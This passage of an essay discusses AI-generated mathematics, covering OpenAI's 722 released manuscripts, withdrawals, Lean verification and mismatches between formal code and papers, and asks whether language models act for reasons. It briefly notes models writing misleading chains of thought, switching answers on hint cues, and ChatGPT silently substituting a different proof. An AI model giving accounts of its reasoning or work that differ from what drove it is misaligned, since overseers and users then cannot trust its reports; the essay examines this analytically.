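If the user only wants to know what 17 × 24 is, none of these tests matter, because the calculation is correct even if the model copied the user's figure. The same applies on a much larger scale to the mathematical papers that OpenAI published a month after Astra.

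On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, produced largely by a model it hadn't made public. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI included summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the families, so outsiders know little about how the model arrived at its other proofs. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can replicate it.

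But mathematicians can read a proof without knowing where it came from, and they soon found mistakes. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised another fourteen.

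None of the three withdrawn papers had a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had such a proof. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. If the kernel works properly, a theorem whose proof it accepts is true, even if the model guessed the proof, copied it or wrote a misleading chain of thought while producing it.

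Sometimes a computer's check is nearly the only evidence that a proof is correct. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the code the next day and declared "full confidence" in the proof. Lean has had bugs, but its kernel has versions in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to affect all of them.

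What the kernel can't tell us is whether the theorem it checked is the one we wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

In Lean, zero is a natural number. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero and *n* is 3, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any proof of it, which would reveal the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. Suppose somebody requires *n* to be at least 3 and, by a slip, also at most 2. No number satisfies both conditions, so Lean would accept a very short proof that has nothing to do with Fermat.

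An expert would spot either mistake in a line of code, but some statements are much longer. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions. It also counts 290 of OpenAI's theorems that come with Lean code, and says that in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think a computer has checked its main result.

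Even if the formal statement is the right one, the *written* proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad proof that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1.

The bad proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. They asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean's acceptance of this proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that the argument they submitted is valid. Like the Commission's lawyers in *Chenery*, ChatGPT defended a conclusion on grounds other than those originally given for it.

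Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, its September 2026 answer to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. At one step, the paper claims to control *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs *m* + 5, and the code proves it by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the theorem holds, but mathematicians who want to use a lemma from the paper will have to check it themselves.

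Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical writing into Lean, because resolving the ambiguities in the writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their claim is about all possible texts, so a mathematician can still compare one paper with its code.

### What a reader learns from a proof

Mathematicians usually want more from a proof than certainty that the theorem is true. Benjamin Friedman says in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims Lean has verified, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He compares it with being convinced for oneself, using an example from David Bessis. Someone who doubts that a straight line can cross a circle at no more than two points can try to picture one that crosses it at three. They will fail, and will start to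 see why it can't be done.

Lean's certificate gives someone who doubts a theorem an excellent reason to accept it, but it doesn't explain why the theorem is true to someone who already accepts it. A readable proof might help both, but some of OpenAI's manuscripts are not readable. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems and couldn't understand it. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

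A proof can fully support its conclusion and still leave out what an expert wanted to know. Other papers in the collection may be better written, though, and someone may eventually turn the unreadable ones into explanations.

### Does a model act on reasons?

Suppose the model that assessed Mira's file recommended refusing her the loan because of her income, meaning it would have recommended the loan if her income had been higher. Her income is then part of an explanatory reason for the recommendation. It is less clear whether her income was also the model's *motivating* reason, because we don't know whether a language model can act on considerations at all.

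One argument that a language model can act for a reason draws on Daniel Dennett's view that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as though it has them. People already treat chatbots this way. The model also seems to fit Hieronymi's formula for acting for a reason, since it compares Mira's payslip with her rent record and settles on a recommendation. If the bank tells the model that the payslip was somebody else's, it will probably reconsider, as we would expect if the recommendation rested on Mira's income.

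A sceptic can reply that a thermostat also responds to the facts. It turns the heating off because the room is warm, and would have left it on if the room had been cold, but nobody thinks that warmth is its reason. In the sceptic's view, a language model is never in doubt and doesn't settle questions. It only produces the kind of text that someone who had settled a question would write, and if the bank runs the same file again, it may recommend the opposite.

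The comparison with a thermostat seems unfair in one way. A thermostat carries on as before if you tell it that its sensor is faulty, whereas a model can respond to the objection that a low income is a poor guide to repayment. People, too, can be inconsistent from one day to the next. But a good imitation of reasoning would also respond sensibly to objections, so more behaviour of this kind may not persuade the sceptic. The disagreement is at least partly about what acting for a reason requires, and more experiments on models can't settle that.

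The hint tests raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A professor's opinion is decent evidence, so a model that switches to C may be relying on it as a reason, as a student would. The model could also be treating black squares beside an answer as a clue, or the squares could just push it towards that answer, as the face at the window made a man knock over a cup. The test measures only whether the cue changed the answer, so it can't distinguish these cases.

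Whether Mira's income *supports* refusing her doesn't depend on whether a language model can be moved by a reason, just as a theorem's truth doesn't depend on whether its author can think. Some questions about what produced the recommendation don't depend on it either. For example, the bank can test whether the income figure affected the recommendation by changing the figure and running the file again, several times if the output varies.

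The dispute matters when somebody asks what the model's *own* reason was. If models have no motivating reasons, the question wrongly assumes there was one, and the bank should say so instead of copying out the chain of thought. If models do have them, the question has an answer, but finding what changed the output may not reveal it, just as Adede's remark affected So-Hyun's belief without being her reason for it. Mira may never need to ask this question. If she wants to know which facts in her file led to the refusal, the bank can investigate that whether or not the model acts on reasons.
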